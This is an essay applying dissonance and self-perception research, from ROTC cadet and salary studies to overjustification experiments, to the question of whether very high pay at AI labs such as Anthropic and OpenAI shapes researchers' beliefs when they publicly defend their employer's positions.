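The cadets filled in the questionnaire at least nine months after learning their draft numbers, and most had known them for well over a year. Staw thought the change in their attitudes had lasted longer than such changes usually do in a laboratory because the conflict kept coming back. A student who misleads a stranger once can forget about it, but a bound cadet had classes and drills every week and an obligation to the Army at the end. A researcher who repeats a doubtful company position in meeting after meeting is in this respect more like the cadet than the Stanford student.

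### How much can 74 cadets show?

These results probably don't show very much on their own. The reported statistics imply a difference in satisfaction of nearly 0.6 standard deviations between the safest and most at-risk groups, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to about 1.1 points on the five-point scale, so the real difference could be trivial or very large. When Staw combined the two satisfaction measures and compared all three groups at once, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .052), though a test for a steady rise across the groups met it.

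A study with groups this small has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. The draft lottery was a major event, so its effect may well have been larger than usual, but a single result near the significance threshold from such a small study could also be due to chance.

These figures exclude the Urbana campus, where contracted cadets with safe numbers left more often than the others. The contract evidently didn't keep people from leaving there as it did elsewhere. Staw analyzed these men separately and left their attitudes out of the main test, which removed 61 of the 135 questionnaires from cadets who had signed a contract.

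Dropping almost half of a group after looking at some of the data is usually a bad sign, but it is easier to defend here because the decision depended on who had left, not on how satisfied they were. The men who stayed at Urbana despite having safe numbers had probably liked ROTC to begin with, so including them would have tended to favor the dissonance prediction even if dissonance had no effect.

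Staw also measured how far the cadets identified with ROTC, whether they wanted an Army career and how well they fitted in with other members. These results matter more for a question about belief. None of the measures differed reliably between the groups, though the men with safe numbers gave the most favorable answers on every one. Two items came close to significance, attitude toward an Army career and speaking out in defense of ROTC. The second is the nearest thing in the study to advocacy for an employer. A small real effect could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency for men who were more satisfied with ROTC to answer every question about it a little more favorably.

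### A weak form and a strong form

The largest field test of the idea used salaries, so it is the closest to the question about AI labs. In *Effects of Job Alternatives, Extrinsic Rewards, and Behavioral Commitment*, Pfeffer and Lawler (1980) analyzed 1969 survey responses from 4,058 American college and university teachers. They counted people as committed if they had tenure or had been at the institution for a long time, and examined how salary related to satisfaction with the institution.

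Better pay was associated with greater satisfaction among uncommitted teachers but not among committed ones. Pfeffer and Lawler concluded that the data supported a weak form of the insufficient justification hypothesis but not a strong one.

The difference between the two forms is easiest to see in terms of slopes. Let b be the increase in satisfaction per extra unit of salary among people who are not committed, and let b + c be the increase among people who are.

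- If commitment makes no difference, c is zero and pay has the same relationship with satisfaction in both groups.
- The **weak form** holds that c is negative. Pay matters less to the satisfaction of committed people, and may not matter at all.
- The **strong form** holds that b + c is negative. Among committed people, those with higher pay are actually less satisfied.

In Pfeffer and Lawler's data, higher rewards went with greater satisfaction among people who weren't committed to their jobs, but had roughly no relation to satisfaction among those who were. The bound cadets showed the strong form of the effect, in which those with the better reward were less satisfied.

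The provisional prediction that very high pay helps a researcher keep private doubts depends on something like the strong form, in which more pay leads to less conviction. Under the weak form, two committed researchers would be about equally convinced whatever the lab paid each of them.

The line could be flat among the committed even if no one justified anything. Badly paid teachers who were unhappy may have left over the years, as the unbound cadets did, leaving those who liked the place for other reasons. That alone could flatten the line. People may also get used to their salaries. Pfeffer and Lawler compared different people at a single time, and salaries weren't assigned at random.

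The same weakness could also have hidden a strong effect. Along with higher salaries, successful professors tend to get better students, lighter teaching and more respect, which presumably make them more satisfied. If high pay by itself reduced satisfaction a little, these other advantages might cancel out the reduction.

Tenure is also a very different commitment from a military contract, because it binds the university more than the professor. A tenured professor who leaves gives up something valuable but doesn't have to persuade a board of officers first. An AI researcher with a large block of unvested shares is probably somewhere between the two.

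Pfeffer and Lawler found that commitment affected the salary relationship more among teachers who had recently had another job available. This fits dissonance theory fairly well, since people who choose to stay when they could have left need a reason for their choice. But it also fits the explanation based on departures, because these teachers had an opportunity to leave if they were unhappy.

This detail may be the most interesting in the study for lab staff, because many of them could probably work for a competitor, and turning down an offer is a much more deliberate act than continuing to come to work. If the finding carries over, researchers who recently turned down an offer may be the ones whose attachment to the lab depends least on pay.

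### People who work for nothing

Volunteers seem to be the extreme case of insufficient justification because they get no pay. In *Sufficiency of justification*, Pearce predicted that volunteers would make up for this in their attitudes, and compared them with paid staff. The two groups' job attitudes and motivation mostly differed as the theory predicts, except for intrinsic motivation, which means doing work because it is interesting or enjoyable.

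This exception damages the theory. In the Stanford experiment, the men who got $1 came to see putting spools on a tray as more enjoyable than the others did. If lack of pay has the same effect on volunteers, we would expect to see it first in their intrinsic motivation.

It is also surprising because people who dislike a kind of work can choose not to volunteer for it, so volunteers ought to find their work more interesting than employees do even if dissonance has no effect on them. One possibility is that volunteers already have enough reasons to do the work. Someone who spends an evening helping people can justify the time by the help they gave, without needing to find the tasks fascinating. In the ratio D / (D + C), a good cause adds to C just as money does.

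Nobody assigned people at random to be volunteers or employees, and those who choose unpaid work presumably care more about it from the start. Pearce's results are therefore compatible with insufficient justification but don't give it much independent support.

### Choosing the job in the first place

Dissonance might also start earlier, with the decision to take a job. The theory implies that someone who has freely made a choice that is hard to undo has a motive to find good reasons for it afterwards.

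It would be hard to confirm this by asking employees how freely they had chosen their jobs. A graduate who gets exactly the job they wanted will probably say that the choice was free and have no wish to reverse it. Someone who took the only offer available, or needed the money, will say the opposite. If the graduate turned out to be more satisfied, it might just be because the job was better.

Choice made no difference in the 19-country essay experiment, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the students had only a few moments to decide about five minutes of writing. People discuss their choice of employer with their families, announce it to their friends and live with it every day, so they seem much more likely to need to defend it afterwards. Researchers would also make this choice before saying anything in public on the lab's behalf. Someone who has turned down a university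 post to join a lab may already have started to think better of the lab's plans, and a later talk in favor of those plans would then go against their own views less than it would have a year earlier.

### From liking a job to believing a claim

All of these studies measured how people felt about an organization or their work, not their beliefs about facts. A cadet could enjoy ROTC and still think the war was a mistake, and a researcher can be very happy at a lab and still think its next model is dangerous. Satisfaction is also easier to adjust than a factual belief, because little evidence could show people that they are wrong about whether they like their jobs. Test results, incidents and arguments with colleagues can all challenge a belief that a model is safe.

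That difference should make factual beliefs more resistant to insufficient justification, although perhaps not by much where the evidence is poor. Nobody can yet check a claim about what AI systems will do in ten years, so a researcher has considerable freedom in what to believe about it. People who have come to like an employer may also become less willing to believe bad things about it, in which case these studies measured an early step toward a change of belief. But the results for the bound cadets support this only weakly, since even their willingness to defend ROTC did not clearly differ.

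The other difficulty is that none of these studies included salaries anywhere near those of the best-paid lab researchers. The cadets lost a very large benefit, since avoiding the draft could mean avoiding combat, but it was not money and it couldn't grow. The American professors in 1969 earned ordinary professional salaries. Within that range, pay made no difference to the satisfaction of the committed ones, but we can't infer from that what would happen at salaries twenty or fifty times as high, where people could afford to retire after a few years and would have to find some other explanation for staying.

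## What is an AI lab researcher's pay a justification for?

Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its pay before it could sell shares to the public. It applied to join the Nasdaq stock exchange in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and trading began on November 19. The company sold its shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

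Anthropic reported in a prospectus update that it spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts this at $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This is an average for all employees, including lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, not for researchers alone.

It also leaves out most of what early staff have gained, because companies generally record the cost of a share award at its value on the day they grant it, and Anthropic's shares have since risen enormously. These awards include options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has stayed long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied all the outstanding awards by $83 and divided by about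 5,300 employees to get $43.9 million each.

Few employees can have holdings close to that average. The prospectus gives only totals, and people who joined early presumably hold far more than recent recruits. Employees also have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, and then pay tax. More than a third of the total was restricted stock units held by employees who had not yet worked long enough to receive the shares.

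OpenAI is private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026. But its British subsidiary has to file accounts, which Ingham (2026) describes in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them. Salaries averaged roughly £794,000, and shares made up about two thirds of the total cost.

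These figures are also averages for all staff. The London office employs people in sales and government affairs, and the biggest packages go to AI researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. The average package is 58 times the median pay of a full-time worker in Britain.

The average in Fore's (2026) *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* again covers every kind of employee. CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* adds that this is seven times what Google's staff received before its 2004 listing, after adjusting for inflation.

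Figures for researchers alone are harder to find. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing Business Insider, reports base salaries at OpenAI of $245,000 to $685,000 for AI researchers and $165,000 to $290,000 for sales staff. These figures come from filings about foreign hires in late 2025 and exclude shares and bonuses, which may well be worth more than the salary.

### How much of it is cash

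Lab staff can sell some of their shares before their company is listed on a stock market. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI held at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic, which is younger, held its first sale in May 2025.

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day Anthropic listed, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Many of them can't sell or give away most of the rest until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The seven founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026).

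Some lab researchers could therefore stop working tomorrow and live very comfortably, which makes their salary a poor explanation for why they stay.

### Three ways to count the same pay

To apply insufficient justification to these sums, we need to know what they give the researcher a reason to do. Suppose a researcher earns W at a lab, could earn A in the best other job on offer, and would earn W₀ at the same lab after declining to defend one of its positions in public.

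- **Total pay** is W.
- **Comparative pay** is W − A, which is what the researcher gains by working for this lab instead of somewhere else.
- **Advocacy-specific pay** is W − W₀, which is what the researcher gains by speaking.

A Stanford student who refused to mislead the stranger gave up $20, and nobody else was offering him money to do it. All three amounts were the same, so Festinger and Carlsmith did not need to distinguish them.

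A lab researcher's total pay, comparative pay and advocacy-specific pay can be very different. A researcher might earn $3 million, have an offer of $2.9 million from a rival, and be able to skip a conference talk without penalty. Their total pay is then $3 million, their comparative pay is $100,000, and their advocacy-specific pay is zero. We can't tell from the $1 and $20 experiment which of these matters.

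### Paid for the job or for the talk?

In the ratio D / (D + C), C stands for the reasons that fit with a statement. Strictly speaking, pay counts toward C only if it was a reason for making that statement.

For most researchers, pay probably wasn't much of a justification for giving a talk. IT之家 puts the average package at OpenAI's London office at about £1,000 an hour. At that rate a researcher earns £500 during half an hour on stage, nearly three times the $20 payment in today's money. But the researcher would have earned the same £500 at their desk, so the money doesn't explain why they gave the talk.

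What the pay justifies depends on the job. Nearly all of a lobbyist's salary is for arguing the company's case to officials. If high pay helps people keep their private doubts, it should do so more reliably for a lab's lobbyists than for its scientists.

One reason pay may still matter for the researchers is that people don't keep careful track of what their salary is for. A researcher who feels uneasy after a talk can think "It's my job", and this may be enough to ease the discomfort even if the talk was optional. The theory is about what people know and think, so a loose justification might work as well as a strict one. No known experiment has compared a payment for one statement with a salary that people would get anyway.

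The other reason is that refusing could be risky. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares, and thinks that declining to defend a release would add one percentage point to the chance of losing the job before those shares vest. The expected cost of declining is then $100,000, more than 400 times the Stanford payment in today's money. This risk can exist even if nobody at the lab has threatened anything. Few people would do this calculation explicitly, but many would notice that they have a lot to lose and little to gain by refusing.

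Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticize the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. Because the terms penalized criticism and applied to people who were leaving, they aren't a close match for payment to praise a product. But they show that W₀ can be far below W.

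### When a rival would pay the same

Comparative pay matters for a researcher's belief about why they work at a particular lab. If another lab would pay as much, money doesn't explain their choice of employer, though it still explains why they work in AI and not at a university.

Many researchers are probably in this position. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic competing with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for the same researchers and engineers, with base salaries above $400,000. If several companies would hire a researcher on similar terms, pay can't justify choosing one over the others. The researcher needs another reason for being at this particular lab, and an obvious candidate is that it is more careful or more honest than its competitors.

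The more specific prediction is that high pay across the industry will leave researchers' doubts about building advanced AI mostly unchanged, because it gives them an outside reason to do the work. It gives them no outside reason to prefer their own lab, so they should gradually come to believe in whatever sets that lab apart. A researcher might still think the race to build more capable models is a mistake, while growing surer every year that their employer is the best company to be in it.

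That combination would be weak evidence for dissonance, though it may sound familiar to people who know lab staff, because either of two other things could produce it. People who think one lab is more careful than the others will tend to apply there, and once hired they hear far more about their colleagues' safety work than about anyone else's.

Share awards complicate the comparison, because two colleagues who do the same work can be paid very different amounts relative to what rivals would offer them. An option to buy at $2.91 was worth about $80 at the offer price. A researcher with many such options still to vest would need an extraordinary offer to break even by leaving, whereas someone hired last month at the current share price could probably get similar terms elsewhere. If the reasoning about rival offers is right, the new recruit needs to believe in the lab more than the veteran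 does.

But the options are a reason to stay only if the veteran has yet to earn them, because people normally keep the shares they already own when they leave. Those shares are still a stake in the lab's success, which may affect belief in another way. The average of $43.9 million mixes earned and unearned awards, so it is a poor measure of how much money is keeping anyone at the lab.

### Turning down more money

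Some researchers could earn more elsewhere, so their comparative pay is negative. In dissonance theory, the attractive features of a rejected option clash with having rejected it. For someone who turned down a larger offer, the forgone money therefore counts toward D.

Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher who had cofounded a start-up (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*). Refusals are harder to document, because the people who announce them usually have a motive for doing so. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had been offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted so far. He may have been right, but the claim also makes his staff look loyal.

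Even a real refusal of a rival's offer may cost a researcher less than it seems to. If the rival offers $20 million and the researcher would forfeit $18 million in unvested shares by leaving, refusing costs $2 million.

A person can also give up money without feeling dissonance. Sanders and Schneier cite studies which found that researchers accept salaries roughly 20% lower for industry jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. These researchers know what they are getting in return. The lost pay adds to D in the ratio, but the freedom to publish adds to C, possibly by more.

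Which act the dissonance is about also matters. Knowing that they turned down more money conflicts with a researcher's decision to stay at the lab, while doubting that a model is safe conflicts with having vouched for it in a talk. Refusing the offer doesn't make the talk any less honest, but one belief would resolve both conflicts. A researcher who decides that the lab really is acting responsibly has a good reason for having stayed and no longer needs to feel bad about the talk. A refused offer might therefore make someone more likely to believe what they say on the lab's behalf, though this chain of reasoning is longer than any the experiments tested.

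Pfeffer and Lawler's finding about professors with recent job alternatives partly fits this idea. As with almost everything in this area, the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who already believe strongly in a lab are the most likely to refuse to leave it.

### Shares that haven't vested

Most large share awards at the labs vest over several years. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, receive some of theirs in quarterly installments while they remain at the company, as Gerut (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Ordinary employees' restricted stock units also vest only if they stay, although their schedules may differ.

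An employee who resigns before an award vests loses it, so vesting ties the person to the job. The ban on selling shares that follows a listing only delays the money, because an employee who resigns during the ban normally keeps the shares.

In the theory, unvested shares could push belief in opposite directions. They give a researcher an outside reason to stay, which adds to C and should reduce the need to believe in the lab. They also make leaving expensive, and a researcher who can't comfortably leave has one fewer way to end the conflict and may change their opinion instead, as the bound ROTC cadets seem to have done.

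Finally, unvested awards may make researchers feel they have less choice about staying. A researcher with $10 million due next year might honestly say "I can't afford to leave now". If Linder, Cooper and Jones were right that higher pay produces more belief in people who can't refuse, a large unvested award could reverse the usual prediction that higher pay produces less belief. But the 19-country replication cast doubt on the role of choice, so this possibility deserves little weight.

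Someone with a multimillion-dollar award also hardly seems trapped in the way a conscript is. The researcher agreed to the schedule, and people do leave. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. The award presumably feels more like a constraint to someone who has already bought a house counting on the money.

Vesting allows a useful comparison, because on the day a large award vests, a researcher loses an outside reason for staying while the work and the evidence about safety stay the same. If insufficient justification applies, those who stay should become more convinced that the lab deserves their support. The draft lottery similarly took away an outside reason for staying from the cadets with safe numbers. But researchers whose shares have just vested are free to go, so those who remain could be more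 convinced on average only because doubters left, as could have happened among the cadets without a contract.

### When the money is uncomfortable

So far pay has counted only as a reason for what someone does. But a researcher who thinks advanced AI might kill a lot of people, and who is getting rich by building it, may be troubled by the wealth itself. The thought "I am making millions from this" clashes with "This may be a terrible thing to do", so pay would then add to D as well as to C.

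What happens next depends on which it adds to faster. Suppose D is 10 and C is 30 before we count the pay, and that each unit of pay adds *a* to C and *b* to D. After P units, the ratio is

(10 + *b*P) / (40 + (*a* + *b*)P).

As P grows, the ratio approaches *b* / (*a* + *b*). Higher pay lowers the ratio only if *b*/*a* is smaller than the original D/C, which here is one third. If each unit of pay adds 3 to the reasons and 1 to the discomfort, the ratio stays at 0.25 whatever the salary. If it adds 1 to each, the ratio rises toward 0.5, so the highest-paid researchers feel the most pressure to decide that the work is safe.

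None of these numbers has an empirical basis, but the condition seems sensible. A researcher with no moral worries about the work has a *b* close to zero, and more pay can only make them more comfortable. For someone with serious worries, very high pay could increase the discomfort. Festinger's original experiment couldn't have detected this, since $20 for telling a stranger that a boring task was fun was hardly enough to feel guilty about.

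Giving the money away is one way to relieve the discomfort without changing one's mind about the risks. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. The pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and Pollard puts it at $112 billion at the offer price. Employees can have their gifts matched at up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

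A researcher who plans to donate most of their shares can think of the pay as money for malaria nets or animal welfare. The pay then becomes another reason for doing the job instead of a source of discomfort, which reduces D and increases C in the ratio. If this works, generous donors should be under less pressure than their colleagues to believe that the lab's models are safe.

A promise might have some of this effect before anyone has given anything. Anthropic describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing, but breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing. The pledge isn't good evidence that the founders feel uneasy about their wealth. Pollard recounts that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, were already discussing which charities do the most good when they shared a car as doctoral students, long before they were rich.

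### One doubt, three researchers

Much depends on how we count the pay. For example, three researchers at one lab might each doubt that a new model is safe enough to release, but each give a talk saying that it is. All three could have declined without penalty.

One researcher earns $1 million, and their best alternative is a university job at $200,000. Another earns $3 million and has an equal offer from a rival. A third earns $5 million and recently turned down $6 million to go elsewhere.

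Now assign some invented weights. The clash between doubting the model and vouching for it counts as 10 in D for each of them. Each also has modest reasons for giving the talk that have nothing to do with money, such as helping colleagues, and these count as 5 in C. When pay counts as a reason, every $1 million adds 10 to C. When a researcher has given up pay, every $1 million adds 10 to D. The ratio D / (D + C) then comes out as follows:

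| Researcher | Counting total pay | Counting comparative pay | Counting advocacy-specific pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $1 million, no comparable offer | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/23 = 0.43 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Earns $3 million, equal offer | 10/45 = 0.22 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Earns $5 million, refused $6 million | 10/65 = 0.15 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

If total pay is what counts, the best-paid researcher has the least dissonance and should be the most likely to keep doubting. This is the simple prediction from the $1 and $20 experiment.

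Counting comparative pay reverses the order. The researcher on $5 million gives up $1 million by working at this lab, so that person has the most dissonance and should move furthest toward believing the talk. If only advocacy-specific pay counts, the three researchers are in the same position and their salaries don't predict who will change their mind.

Advocacy-specific pay is probably the right measure for a single optional talk, because it is the most like the $20. Comparative pay seems better suited to the broader belief that the lab deserves one's support, since people have to reconsider that belief whenever a recruiter calls. Total pay seems to be the right measure only for people with no real alternative, and for them it is nearly the same as comparative pay. This is a problem for the idea that very high salaries protect lab researchers' private judgment, because the best-paid researchers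 usually have the most offers.

The weights are arbitrary, and the results depend on them. Suppose the researcher paid $5 million refused the rival's offer because the rival would not let its staff publish, and that this adds 35 to C. The ratio under comparative pay falls from 0.80 to 20/60, or 0.33, which is lower than for the researcher with no comparable offer. The weight given to money may also not rise in proportion to the amount, since a fifth million surely matters less to most people than the first.

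Nobody can measure these weights. Psychologists could ask researchers how much the pay mattered to them, but people reduce dissonance partly by changing how important they think their reasons are, so the answers would reflect the process under study. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could make the theory fit almost any pattern of belief among lab staff. The facts behind the weights are much easier to establish, such as whether a researcher had a rival offer and when their shares vest under the contract.

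## What does self-perception theory predict?

The ratio D / (D + C) describes a discomfort that is hard to observe. In the 1960s Daryl Bem proposed an explanation of the same experiments that doesn't involve discomfort. His self-perception theory holds that people often infer their own attitudes, as an observer would, from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. In one of Bem's examples, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he must, because he is always eating it.

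The circumstances matter because they may explain the behavior on their own. If the man's doctor has ordered him to eat brown bread, his eating it is poor evidence of his tastes, even to him. Similarly, a Stanford student who praised a dull task for $1 has no good explanation except that he partly meant it. A student who got $20 can explain his praise by the money, so he learns little about his opinion from it.

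Unlike dissonance theory, which covers only people who say things they doubt, Bem's self-perception theory covers anyone who speaks for a lab, including people who agree with everything they say.

### Guessing what Bob Downing thought

If people infer their own attitudes the way an observer would, observers should reproduce the results of a dissonance experiment without taking part in it. In 1967 Bem played 75 undergraduates a recording about a student called Bob Downing, who had done the Stanford tasks. One group heard only about the tasks. The others also heard that Downing had accepted $1 or $20 to tell a woman that the tasks were fun, and heard him tell her so.

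The observers then guessed how much he had enjoyed the tasks, on the original scale from −5 to +5. They guessed +0.52 on average if he got $1, −1.96 if he got $20 and −1.56 if he had told no lie. The guesses follow the same pattern as the Stanford results, with a larger gap between the two payments, although the observers had told no lie to feel bad about.

The study shows that the pattern can arise without discomfort, but not that this is what happened at Stanford. Unlike the real students, who knew how bored they were, Downing's observers didn't know how bored he had been. In 1968 Russell Jones and colleagues found that observers who knew more about the participants' starting opinions no longer reproduced the usual results. Bem answered that participants forget those opinions. He and Keith McConnell reported in 1970 that people whose views had just changed tended to remember having held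 the new view all along.

Sivacek (1980), in *An Incentive-Aroused Suspicion Analysis of the Overjustification Effect*, raised a different objection, that the observers may have taken the $20 as a hint that something was wrong with the request. Sivacek and William Crano had tested this by telling observers that a random draw had fixed the payment before Downing agreed to speak. Those observers saw no difference between the $1 man and the $20 man. Bem's theory has trouble explaining this, because $20 is just as good a reason to speak when a draw sets the amount. If the objection is right, a salary that every company in the industry pays shouldn't make anyone discount what a researcher says, because it doesn't hint that anything is wrong with a particular request.

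Still, people can be unsure of what they think. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their opinions on political issues and then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants failed to correct about half of the changes. Their opinions shifted toward the false answers, and part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was larger when participants had also explained why they held the view. This supports the first half of Bem's theory, that people use evidence about their own past, but it doesn't test the half about discounting, because nobody was rewarded for a particular answer.

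### A pill and a booth

Researchers tested whether discomfort contributes to attitude change by giving people something else to blame the discomfort on. The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* describes a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in which students took a pill that had no real effect and then wrote an essay against their own opinion. The experimenters told some of them that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it would do nothing.

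Among students who felt free to refuse, support for the essay's position averaged 9.1 on a 31-point scale when they expected the pill to have no effect. Those who expected it to make them tense averaged 3.4, about the same as students who had no choice. Presumably they felt bad, blamed the pill and saw no need to change their minds. Those who expected it to relax them averaged 13.4, perhaps because feeling tense despite the pill made the essay seem more troubling. Bem's theory does not obviously explain these differences, since the pill changed neither the essay nor the reasons for writing it. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Cooper also took skin measurements and found stronger signs of arousal in students who had freely written against their own view.

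So people probably do feel some discomfort, at least when they argue for something they reject. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that each theory is right about different statements. They used two terms from persuasion research. A person's latitude of acceptance is the range of positions they find acceptable, including some that are not quite their own. Their latitude of rejection is the range they find objectionable.

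Students first marked which political positions they found acceptable (their latitude of acceptance) and which they found objectionable (their latitude of rejection). Some then wrote in favor of an acceptable position that wasn't their favorite, and others wrote in favor of an objectionable one. Some students had little choice about writing. The experimenters let some of those who did have a choice blame any tension on the small booth they sat in.

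Students who defended an objectionable position and could blame the booth changed their attitudes no more than the low-choice students did. Students who defended an acceptable position changed their attitudes even if they could blame the booth. Fazio and his coauthors concluded that dissonance explains attitude change when people defend a position they find objectionable, and that self-perception explains it when they find the position acceptable.

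This result now calls for some caution, although psychologists have often treated it as settling the argument. It depends on comparisons with low-choice students, and the much larger 19-country experiment found that choice made no detectable difference. Woodyard's moderate students, who already leaned toward the position in the essay they wrote, didn't move toward it at all, although Bem's theory suggests that they should have.

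### Which theory for which researcher?

People usually join a lab because they find its general position at least tolerable. If the 1977 division is right, self-perception should therefore apply to most of what most researchers say for their employer, and dissonance should apply to the rarer statements they find objectionable.

Many jobs probably involve both positions the employee finds acceptable and positions she finds objectionable. A researcher might prefer two more months of testing before a release, find one month acceptable, and object to releasing immediately. If she defends the one-month plan in public, she feels no discomfort, but she may later take what she said as evidence of what she thinks. One month could then become her preferred position, and immediate release might start to seem reasonable. Nobody has observed this at a lab, but Bem's theory allows her views to shift in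 small steps without the discomfort that might have made her notice.

Bem's theory predicts that high pay would slow the drift in the researcher's beliefs, because she could attribute what she says to her job. Festinger's theory predicts an effect in the same direction when a speaker has doubts, but explains it differently.

By 1972 Bem had limited the theory to cases in which people's internal cues about what they believe are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. This is sensible, but Sivacek complains that it makes the theory hard to refute, since one can always explain a failed prediction by saying that the cues were stronger than expected. The theory also may not apply to lab researchers, who have usually thought about AI for years and so may have clear internal cues about it.

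The best evidence on this comes from Wood (1982), in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*. Wood gave students two minutes to list things they had done in connection with preserving the environment, which nearly all of them favored. A week or two later they agreed to present arguments for preservation to people on campus. Half would get $5 for it and half nothing. They gave their opinions right after agreeing, before they had argued for anything:

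| | $5 | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed few past actions: shift away from preservation | 4.54 | 3.05 |
| Listed many past actions: shift away from preservation | 2.76 | 2.77 |

The payment weakened the opinions of students who could recall few relevant actions, but did not affect the opinions of those who could recall more. The first group also attributed their decision less to belief if they were getting money. The dividing line between the groups was surprisingly low, at about three actions.

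How many facts the students could list about preservation made no reliable difference to the effect of the money. Expertise alone may therefore not protect a researcher from it. What seems to help is a record of having acted on the belief, and much of a lab researcher's record consists of paid work. Someone who organized a reading group on AI safety as a student, or worked on it for a university salary, has evidence that the money can't explain away. A brilliant engineer who took an interest in the subject only after the offer arrived may have very little. (This goes beyond what Wood tested, because students did not choose how many actions they could remember, and those who remembered more also cared more about the issue.)

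### Paying people for what they already like

Bem's theory implies that paying people to do what they already enjoy can lead them to conclude that they never liked it that much, because the pay is a second explanation for why they do it. Psychologists call this overjustification.

Edward Deci published the first well-known test in 1971. Twenty-four students worked on an absorbing block puzzle in three sessions, and Deci secretly timed how long they kept playing when he left the room. In the second session, half of them earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third session, after the payments stopped, these students played for about 50 seconds less than in the first, while the unpaid students played for about 28 seconds more. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

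Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett got a clearer result in 1973 with nursery school children who liked to draw. They promised some children a certificate with a gold star if they drew, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, the children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had been surprised. The surprised children can't have drawn in order to get the certificate, so the result fits Bem's theory well.

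By 1999 there were enough such experiments for Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan to combine 128 of them. They separated the effect on what people did when free to choose from the effect on how interested people said they were. The figures are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the reward reduced interest:

| Reward | Time freely spent on the task | Stated interest |
|---|---|---|
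| For doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Unexpected rewards had no reliable effect, and neither did rewards given just for taking part, whether or not people did the task. The harm came from expected rewards that people had to do the task to get, and it tended to be worse for children than for students.

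Judy Cameron and David Pierce disputed the overall conclusion. Their 1994 review found little harm from rewards in general, and in 2001 they and Katherine Banko argued that the harm was limited to interesting tasks and to certain ways of giving the reward. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. The two sides disagreed mainly about how to sort and summarize the data, and both found harm when people expected a tangible reward just for doing something interesting.

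The right-hand column of the table is more relevant to belief than the left-hand one, and the effects in it are small. An effect of −0.15 would put the average rewarded person at about the 44th percentile of the unrewarded group.

### Is a salary that kind of reward?

The prediction depends on which behavior the researcher is explaining. A salary is like a reward for taking part if the behavior is a single optional talk, since the researcher is paid whether or not they give it. But it is a reward for doing the task if the behavior is the whole job, because the pay stops if the researcher stops working.

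Even then, a salary differs from a gold star in some important ways. Boal and Cummings (1981), in *Cognitive Evaluation Theory*, summarize Richard Guzzo's argument that pay tied to performance reduces interest only if it is conspicuous, large enough to seem the cause of the behavior, unlikely to recur for similar work, and not a symbol of success. Lab pay easily meets the first two conditions. It plainly fails the third and probably the fourth, since a researcher may see a huge offer mainly as proof of great ability. Staw, who had studied the ROTC cadets, reported with colleagues in 1980 that payment reduced interest in a task when people don't normally get paid for it. A job doesn't meet that condition, since almost everybody expects to be paid for one.

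Deci advised organizations to use pay to attract and keep people, but to use other means to motivate them. By that standard, a large fixed salary should do less harm than a bonus for each successful launch.

Boal and Cummings tested the idea outside the laboratory. They hired people through a temporary agency to code property records for a Midwestern city, four hours a day for four days, at $3 an hour. On the third day, some groups got a raise of 25 cents an hour for good work, some got the same raise as a cost-of-living adjustment, and some got no raise. A supervisor secretly noted when people stopped working.

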